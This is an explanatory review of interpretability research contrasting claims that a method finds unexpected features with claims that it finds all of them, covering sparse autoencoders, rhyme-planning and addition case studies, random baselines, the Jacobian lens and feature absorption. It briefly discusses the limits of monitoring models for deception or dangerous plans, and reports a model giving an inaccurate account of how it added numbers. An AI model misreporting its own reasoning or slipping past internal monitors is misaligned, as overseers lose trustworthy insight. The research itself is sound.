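# Finding Some Unexpected Features and Finding All of Them in Interpretability Research

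## Two claims about finding features, and the terms needed to compare them

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model arrives at its outputs by examining its internals. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire their abilities in training rather than from rules written by a programmer, so nobody has a list of the properties of text that such a model tracks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find them. Concept-based work starts from concepts the researcher already has in mind and looks for the parts of the model that match them. Reverse engineering first splits the model's internal state into components and then investigates what each one does, so it is much more likely to find a property that nobody thought to look for.

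People can make two different claims from finds of that sort. A discovery claim is that a method surfaces at least one feature (roughly, a property that the model represents internally) that nobody had specified beforehand. A completeness claim is that the method surfaces every feature in some stated collection, the reference set. One well-documented example is enough to establish a discovery claim. Even a thousand examples may not establish a completeness claim, because the reference set may contain other features that the method missed. A single missed feature refutes the completeness claim but doesn't affect the discovery claim. Examples prove completeness only if someone has an independent list of the whole set and checks that the method finds every entry.

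The best-known studies in this area made only the weaker claim at first. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, studied a language model with a single layer and called its detailed case studies an "existence proof". The follow-up on a commercial model, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), presented its first four examples as a demonstration that interpretable features exist and left stronger claims for later.

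"Unspecified" is a fairly weak condition. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) count a concept as unknown when the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question at hand, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, someone who studies news headlines knows what surprise is but may not have known that it predicts clicks.

### Activations, features and superposition

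When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or a fragment of one). These numbers are the model's activations, and a list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, such a point is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$x = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_Ma_M$$

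Here *x* is the activation, each *a* is a direction in the space, each *z* is the strength of one feature on this input, and *M* is the number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its features would include being about tennis, mentioning Novak Djokovic, describing an event in England and reporting a decisive victory. Nearly every other *z* would be zero, because most features, such as being about cats or algebraic geometry, don't apply to the headline.

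Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are, and they report that the strong version is false for some models. The weak version is enough to support a discovery claim, because a method that looks for directions can find an unexpected feature even if only a few features are directions. Using the same method to claim that every feature has been found requires the strong version, since the method would miss anything the model represents in another form.

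A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but small networks can represent more than *d* features in it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training networks to squeeze a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones, as many as there were dimensions, and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely active, the networks kept more features than dimensions by representing them along overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

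*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example of storing two features in one number. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. The stored number, *h*, is the first feature minus the second. If *h* is 1, the first feature is active, and if *h* is −1, the second is. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel and *h* is 0, as if neither were there. This happens with probability *p*², and the readout recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when *p* = 1%. The best purely linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

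The width of a layer therefore puts no simple limit on the number of features, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg describe as unknown and likely very large. A feature can also be present and recoverable even when a linear test for it scores poorly, so a failed search is only weak evidence that the feature is absent. Shi and colleagues think the question "How many features does a model have?" needs rewording. The question could refer to the number of features a layer can represent, the number it can make readable at the same time, or the number it can compute. There may also be no definite set of features to count.

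The ambiguity of the word "feature" adds to the problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). If the same word names both a property of the model and the researcher's tool for detecting it, "we found 34 million features" sounds like a complete count of the model's own properties. Many researchers therefore call the learned unit a latent and keep "feature" for what the model represents. Whether a given latent matches a feature is then an empirical question. A concept is a property that a person can put into words, and it may or may not correspond to any feature.

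### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can record *x* in the equation above, but they don't know the directions or the strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that estimates both.

An encoder takes in the activation *x* and computes a value for each of *F* latents, where *F* is usually much larger than the number of dimensions:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so most latents stay silent on any given token. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few latents that fired, adding up one learned direction *d* for each of them, in proportion to its value, plus a constant:

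$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many recorded activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises activity, and λ sets how heavily, so the loss is lowest when the network rebuilds each activation accurately from a few latents. The penalty includes the length of *d* because training could otherwise shrink every *f* and lengthen every *d* to compensate, avoiding the penalty without becoming any sparser. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest latents, setting the rest to zero.

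The dictionary is the full set of learned directions, and the residual is the part of *x* that the decoder fails to rebuild. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, had about 34 million latents, and an average of fewer than 300 were active per token.

The researcher does not give the autoencoder any concepts to look for, such as tennis or England, so its latents can be surprising. The training objective also doesn't reward covering all of the model's features. It rewards sparse reconstruction, which Templeton and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for what they are after.

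A trained latent is an unlabeled direction. To label it, researchers show a language model texts on which the latent activates strongly, alongside texts on which it does not, and ask what the strongly activating texts have in common. The answer, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", becomes the label. To score the label, they have a language model mark which texts in a sample contain the concept, then check how well those marks agree with the latent's activations.

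A persuasive label is limited evidence that a direction represents a real feature. Shi and colleagues review a 2021 experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. Automated scoring has not solved the problem. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures.

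So the "one good example" that establishes a discovery claim has to meet a fairly demanding standard. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from "some decoder can read it from the activations" up to "the account predicts behaviour that it was not fitted to". Evidence from an intervention belongs near the top of that scale. For instance, Bricken and colleagues had a latent that responds to Arabic script, and when they removed its contribution mid-computation, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. Removing a random direction whose label fit by chance should not have that effect.

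### What "all" can refer to

A completeness claim without a reference set has no definite content, and at least four sets are in play.

A list of known concepts, such as the chemical elements or the London boroughs, is the easiest to handle because it has a fixed length, so a researcher can report the fraction found. But the features in a discovery claim are, by definition, ones that nobody had listed. A perfect score on the elements shows that the method is good at finding concepts people already thought to ask about. Concluding that it is also good at finding other features is an extrapolation.

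"All" can also mean everything needed to rebuild the activations. This standard can be checked by comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals, without a list of features. But good reconstruction does not guarantee a latent for each feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York State would together pick out New York City, with no latent for the city itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, adds that if two features always occur together in the recorded activations, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions, even with more data of the same kind. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a large enough dictionary could rebuild every recorded activation by using a separate latent for each one, which would explain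 nothing about them.

A narrower set contains everything the model uses for one behaviour, such as completing a rhyme or adding two numbers. To test a proposed list of these features, a researcher can keep the listed features, overwrite the rest of the model's state with uninformative values, and check whether the model still produces the behaviour. This is perhaps the most tractable of the four, since it covers one behaviour on a fixed range of inputs, but the result does not carry over to other behaviours.

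Another set is every feature relevant to safety, which is the set that matters most to proposals to enumerate a model's features as a safeguard. Nobody can list its members, because the worry is partly about features that nobody has imagined. It is also hard to tell from a feature's label whether it belongs in the set. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking, but warned that a model may represent the concept of lying, or be capable of lying, without actually lying.

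### Precision, recall and a worked case

Two ratios separate these questions. Precision is the share of what a method returns that is real, and recall is the share of the reference set that the method returns. For a single latent, precision is the share of its firings that occur when the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the latent fires. Bricken and colleagues call a latent's precision specificity and its recall sensitivity.

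Their Arabic-script latent has high precision for a rare property but incomplete recall. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Yet the latent is inactive on some clearly Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent is active instead.

Precision is also easier to measure than recall, because a researcher can inspect what the method returned, while measuring recall requires knowing what it missed. Templeton and colleagues ran into this problem because measuring how reliably a latent responds to an abstract concept requires an unbiased sample of texts that express the concept, and such samples are hard to produce. This difficulty does little harm when the goal is discovery. Peng and colleagues argue in their defence of sparse autoencoders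 that once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop relying on the latent.

Suppose that a method finds 50 features in a model, that follow-up experiments confirm all 50, and that 5 of them surprise the researchers. Precision is 100%, and the 5 surprises make the discovery claim true. Recall is about 83% if the model has 60 features and 0.005% if it has a million, but the researchers would have the same 50 features, labels and successful experiments in both cases. The number of surprises doesn't help them tell the cases apart, because it depends on what they expected, and a team that expected fewer of these features would have reported more surprises, perhaps 20.

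A result is evidence about the total number of features only if it would be more likely under one total than under another. A method with 50 slots that fills all 50 would do so in both models. If a method had 500 slots and left 450 empty, that would be better evidence, because it would suggest there were few features left to find. But the method may have missed features that the model still had. In the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so the dictionary had unused capacity. Templeton and colleagues still thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features. They had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would recognise that they had reached it.

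## Case reports of features nobody was looking for

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. They found that the model often has candidate rhymes in its activations before it writes the first word of the second line. A language model produces text one token at a time, and they had expected this one to improvise, choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Other researchers have since looked for the same thing in other models, which gives some evidence of how far the result extends.

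### Rhymes and sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million latents. It uses a few latents at a time to predict the output of a layer's neurons from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses them to reconstruct an activation. This lets researchers trace how latents in one layer influence those in later layers. For each prompt, the team drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active latents and the arrows show how strongly each contributes to the others and to the output.

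Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Tracing the graph back from "rabbit" led to the line break between the two lines. Latents for words rhyming with "it" fed into latents for "rabbit" and "habit", which were active at the break, before the model had begun the second line.

The graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model, so the team then intervened on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. Steering at other tokens of the prompt had no effect. When they injected latents for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

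The 70% measures how well an injection controls the ending, not how often the model plans without one. Lindsey and colleagues report finding latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model was not planning or the dictionary had no latent for the planned word. The discovery claim is therefore secure for this model, but the method's recall is unknown even for this one behaviour.

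The same tool revealed an odd way of adding. Given 36 + 59, the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and ends in a latent for sums near 92. The other handles only the last digits, where a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a latent for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

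The last-digit latent was also active in places where few people would have thought to test for it, probably even if they were looking for addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers swapped in a latent for adding a 9 to a 9, the model predicted 1998.

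Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They add that even a successful case captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is useful, and few papers give one, but it doesn't measure recall because the researchers chose the prompts and judged what counted as insight.

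### The rhyme result on other models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides the planning claim into two parts, forward and backward planning, and looks for both in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits. Ameisen also worked on the original study.

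In simple cases, such as the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", latents for "accountant" pushed the model towards "an" rather than "a". Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying these latents by five greatly improved its performance, but multiplying randomly chosen latents did not help.

Results on couplets were more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the latents for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their ordinary rhyming, which is evidence of forward planning. But the new words in the middle of the second line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. There was little sign that these models choose earlier words to lead to the rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had.

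*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and did not recover the plan at the line break. Steering at the break with one transcoder for Gemma 2 made the injected word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Another test, without a transcoder, took two poems that differed only in the word that set the rhyme and replaced the model's whole state at the line break in one poem with its state in the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference small enough to be chance.

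Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right. The models tested are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. No software could draw attribution graphs for these transcoders on a home computer, so Jacopin chose latents by the words they promote, which could miss a latent that represents a plan. The test without a transcoder avoids that problem but covers only one model. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes doesn't depend on what Gemma does. The follow-ups do count against the claim that language models in general plan their rhymes, which the original study raised as a possibility but did not try to establish.

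### Concepts that predict clicks

Unexpected features can also help us understand things other than the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people click on a headline. They used data from Upworthy, a website that had shown different visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks.

The method first uses an existing model to turn each headline into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises it. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder with roughly a thousand latents on these embeddings. They then fit a regression that predicts clicks from the latents, adjusting a penalty until exactly 20 latents keep a nonzero weight. Finally, a language model labels each of the 20 with a concept, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", which serves as a hypothesis about what attracts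 or repels clicks.

To test the hypotheses, Movva and colleagues had another language model read headlines not used in the search and mark which concepts each one contained. They put all 20 concepts into a single regression and counted those that predicted clicks at a significance level of 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses. They compared the results with those of three other methods, each also proposing 20 hypotheses per dataset. BERTopic groups texts into topics, NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its neurons, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses directly. The other datasets were restaurant reviews, with the star rating as the outcome, and US Congress speeches, with the speaker's party as the outcome.

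| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Significant, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Headlines about surprise or embarrassment drew more clicks, while headlines that asked the reader a question or described something good for a community drew fewer. The autoencoder had a large advantage in the number of findings but a smaller one in prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 20 headline concepts together scored 0.69, against 0.66 for the best alternative. On reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better than the autoencoder did, although its most predictive hypotheses roughly restated the rating, such as that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal.

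The paper also contains a theorem about when a latent's success carries over to its label. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, ignoring the sign, with outcomes between 0 and 1. For a latent *Z* and the concept *C* that labels it,

$$S(C) \;\ge\; S(Z) - \frac{1-\min\{\text{precision},\ \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[C\ \text{absent}],\ \Pr[Z\ \text{silent}]\}}$$

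Most concepts are rare, so the denominator is close to 1. If a latent separates the outcomes by 0.30 and the label has precision and recall of 0.9, the concept must separate them by at least about 0.20. The differences for the 15 headline concepts were only 0.09 to 0.26, so the theorem doesn't guarantee much unless a label matches its latent very closely, and the test on fresh headlines matters more.

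### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues, the five researchers who ran the headline study, build a general argument on it and on the cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Large studies had by then found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives at probing (detecting a given concept) and steering (making a model express one). Both tasks start from a concept the researcher has already chosen, such as basketball players or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the successful studies, the researcher instead asks what predicts clicks, or what the model represents while adding, and the method returns the relevant concepts.

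Sparse autoencoders seem more useful for finding unknown concepts than for detecting or steering with known ones. A reconstruction contains no more information than the original activation and usually less, so a detector that uses the latents starts at a disadvantage to one that uses the activation. For steering, one can just ask the model to mention the bridge, since models have had a lot of training in following instructions. But both methods are of little use to someone who can't yet name the concept. The autoencoder supplies a list short enough to search and specific enough to be informative. If the "rabbit" latent had responded to all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was planning a rhyme.

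*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses latents as tags to compare the outputs of different chatbots. The comparison showed that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, was more careful than its rivals to state its assumptions. Nobody had to propose this difference in advance.

Peng and colleagues list two views that differ from theirs. One is that, even if the distinction is right, the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts, so success at discovery is no reason to put more effort into autoencoders. They reply that many research questions in auditing, medicine and social science have unknown answers. The other is that the distinction is too sharp, because autoencoders may turn out to work well on known concepts too. Peng and colleagues largely grant this and cite some encouraging results.

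The split may also come partly from how the studies are scored. A detection study scores a method on every concept in a fixed list, so each failure lowers the score, whereas a discovery study scores only what the method returns and doesn't penalize it for concepts it misses. Some of the contrast between good and bad results may therefore arise because only the detection studies measure recall. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, since the three rival methods in the headline study were scored just as leniently and still found less.

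### Checking a find without the dictionary

A latent's low recall does little harm in the headline study. Once the search has found the concept of surprise, researchers can mark the headlines that mention it and compare their clicks with those of other headlines, without using the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues point out that the same unreliability would directly produce wrong answers in a detection task.

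This works neatly because the claim is about headlines. For a claim about a model, marking the text is not enough, because a passage can contain a concept that the model doesn't represent, or represents but doesn't use. Researchers have to go back to the activations, but they don't need the original dictionary. They can train a simple classifier on the activations or swap states between prompts, as Jacopin did at the line break.

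Either way, the check can only remove concepts from the list that the search returned. It removed 5 of the 20 headline hypotheses, some of which may be real effects too weak to pass. A real predictor of clicks may be missing from the list because no latent matches it, the regression selected a correlated latent instead, or the language model wrote a poor label. A concept can also attract one group of readers and repel another, so that it seems to have no effect in the pooled data. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for such groups, but the researcher has to specify them.

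In a separate test, Movva and colleagues could check for misses because they knew the answers beforehand. They labelled a Wikipedia article positive if it belonged to any of five chosen topics. Their method recovered two topics exactly and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed New York highways when the true topic was roads across the Northeast. With 15 topics to recover, the average match between proposed and true topics fell from 0.58 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

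### Hindsight, selection and chance

Whether a finding counts as a discovery depends partly on who would have predicted it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had not preregistered any hypotheses or run a blinded comparison, but on whether their cases revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, they write that "our subjective answer is yes". The rhyme case is stronger than most because the result contradicted what they say they expected. Still, the only evidence readers have of that expectation is the team's own recollection, and other researchers had already reported signs of planning in language models. It would take fairly little effort to have several people write down their guesses before anyone opens the graph.

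Movva and colleagues used a more public standard, which was what earlier studies of the same data had found. Five hypotheses from an earlier study of the Upworthy headlines scored 0.59 at predicting clicks, and adding the 15 new ones raised this to 0.70. All 15 remained significant after the researchers controlled for the earlier five. The new hypotheses therefore add something to that study, though an experienced headline writer might not have been surprised by them.

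The size of the search also matters. Among 30 million latents, some will fit almost any story about a given prompt, and a researcher who looks at many prompts and publishes the best will have striking examples even if most of the graphs are useless. The headline study guards against this by testing on fresh data. Its search covered about a thousand latents, but only 20 hypotheses reached the final test, so correcting for 20 comparisons is enough. The rhyme study's closest equivalent is its random sample of 25 poems. Lindsey and colleagues also settled their labels and groupings before measuring intervention effects, which removes one opportunity to adjust the story afterwards.

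Jacopin points out that the original study doesn't report its steering strength, and found that the best strength varied 25-fold between setups. On one small model, replacing a single injected latent with another reasonable choice changed the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability, though even the larger effect left the injected word's probability below 1%. Readers can't see this variation when a paper presents only one hand-picked latent.

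The same procedure might also produce similar finds where there is nothing to discover. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the same models before training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

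They drew 100 latents from every autoencoder and had a language model label them. The language model then had to judge, from the label alone, whether the latent had been active on highlighted tokens. In many settings, labels from random transformers did about as well as labels from trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random transformers was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell the two apart in a one-layer model.

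A likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and that a random network preserves much of this structure. A latent that responds to one word is easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens and found that latents from random transformers tended to respond to one or a few. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run random baselines.

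The result is another reason not to rely on labels alone, but it casts less doubt on the cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku. A latent that responds to sixes and nines in both sums and journal citations is not tracking a single word, and the evidence for it includes interventions that changed the model's output as predicted.

Interventions also need null models. When Jacopin ran the steering procedure on a version of Gemma with random or shuffled weights, it raised the probability of the injected word at most 99-fold, compared with nearly ten million-fold in the trained model. But random latents in the trained model also mostly had their greatest effect at the last token of the prompt. An effect confined to one position may therefore show only where steering of any kind works best. This would not explain the result on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the effective position was several words before the rhyme.

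### What the output format leaves out

A method can reveal only what its output can represent. The attribution graphs, for example, show what the model's neurons compute but treat its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, as fixed. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produces the opposite of "small" in French, the graph was missing a crucial step that seemed to work by changing the attention patterns.

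The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), has a much narrower format: a ranked list of tokens. It estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute a matrix

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

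where *h* with subscripts ℓ and *t* is the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*. The derivative measures how a small change there would alter the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one, *t′*. The average runs over pairs of positions in a thousand prompts, which filters out effects peculiar to one context. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's own output step, which turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

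Even in this narrow format, the lens can turn up words that researchers would be unlikely to test for. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence correctly, but "bridge" and "damn" both appeared near the top of the lens's list. Across 40 concepts, "damn" reached the top five on 82% of trials with this kind of instruction, compared with 30% in the same model before its training as an assistant. It never reached the top five when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model registers its own failure, but they have not ruled out that the word is a response to the instruction itself.

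The basic lens can name a concept only if its name is a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI system reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise that they belong together. A concept with no short name may be spread thinly over many tokens and never reach the top of the list. The researchers can derive directions for longer phrases, but they think their method needs improvement. The list also doesn't show how its entries relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of one thought or of several.

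A concept missing from the list may still be in the model. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some well-practised computations don't pass through the representations it reads. The researchers therefore don't claim that monitoring a model with the lens would be enough to catch a dangerous plan. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, likewise expects the lens to be useful, for example in generating hypotheses about strange behaviour, but limited.

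Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each cluster and learns how to weight the clusters. In practice, the weighting mostly discards clusters that give poor readings. The lens also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original. The output is still a list of tokens, so recall improves only for concepts that such a list can express.

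Other formats have different gaps. A sparse autoencoder can learn a direction for a concept that has no one-word name, but someone then has to label it. Methods that describe an activation in free text, such as natural language autoencoders, can express relations between concepts, but they take more compute and may describe things that aren't there. Using several of these methods on the same model would expose some of the misses, because if one method finds a confirmed feature and another doesn't, the second has missed it. Features that none of the methods can express would still go unnoticed.

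## Checks against lists of known concepts

Case reports give no total against which to count the features found. Researchers can supply one by taking a list compiled by others, such as the chemical elements, confirming that the model can produce the entries when prompted, and counting how many entries have a latent. The fraction that do is the dictionary's recall on that list. Low recall is evidence against any completeness claim whose reference set includes the list, though the strength of that evidence depends on the rule for matching latents to entries and on how the model represents the entries that seem to be missing.

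### Boroughs and elements in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues ran this check in 2024 on three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then wrote a description of each latent, and a human rater decided whether any description singled out the concept. The rule was strict enough that a latent for mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, while one for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, just barely did.

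Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing. The smaller dictionaries covered less and sometimes missed whole topics. For instance, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, but the team found nothing similar in the corresponding part of the smallest one.

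To see what decides whether a concept gets a latent, the team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the autoencoders' training data. (The counts are rough, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb.) Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below

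$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

where *N* is the number of alive latents, meaning those that fired at least once on a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents, so its even-odds point was around one mention in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

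If the relation continues to hold, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes about a billion alive latents, some 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The amount of training data would have to grow in proportion, assuming each concept must appear a fixed number of times for the autoencoder to learn it. Since the computing power needed for training scales with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, it would rise by a factor of roughly 80 × 80, or 6,400. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet took, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods.

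The evidence for this relation comes from three dictionaries for one model, and only from concepts with one-word names. It also doesn't show whether a concept's frequency matters in the autoencoders' training text or in the model's, because the two texts were very similar. If it matters in the autoencoders' text, researchers could fill a gap fairly easily by training the autoencoder on more text about the missing topic. If it matters in the model's text, the model may never have formed a separate feature for the rare concept. It might instead represent a little-known borough through a combination of broader features, in which case the dictionary could have no latent for the borough and still not be missing a feature.

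In 2024, the main open question was whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model at all, and the study was encouraging on that point. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, list it among the publications that made the method popular, and add that the optimism has since faded. Templeton and colleagues thought, based on the coverage results, that larger dictionaries might recover the missing features. They never presented the dictionary as complete, and they still call it incomplete in the version they posted to arXiv in May 2026. Later work mainly changed the meaning of a positive result, by showing that a concept can have a latent that misses many of its instances and that larger dictionaries make this worse.

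### Feature absorption

The borough check used a short phrase for each concept, so it couldn't show whether a latent that fired on the phrase would also fire on other mentions of the concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a systematic reason why it might not, which they call feature absorption.

Suppose that a model has a direction *a* for words that start with S and a direction *b* for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for "short" contains both, *a* + *b*, because "short" always starts with S. An autoencoder could learn one latent for each direction and fire both on "short". Alternatively, its "short" latent could take the combined direction *a* + *b*, and its S latent could stay silent on that word. Both solutions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty, which adds up each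 latent's activity times the length of its direction, differs:

$$\underbrace{1+1=2}_{\text{two latents}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\lVert a+b\rVert=\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41}_{\text{one latent}}$$

The two solutions have the same loss on every other word that starts with S. Training therefore favours the one in which the S latent does not activate on "short". This is also true for autoencoders that limit the number of active latents, because the second solution uses one latent for "short" and the first uses two.

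Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only in the presence of another. They also produced absorption in a small simulation with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they were independent. When one feature could appear only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present.

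They then looked for the effect in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind. One dictionary had a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word, and a latent specific to "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the S direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first took the S component out of its direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

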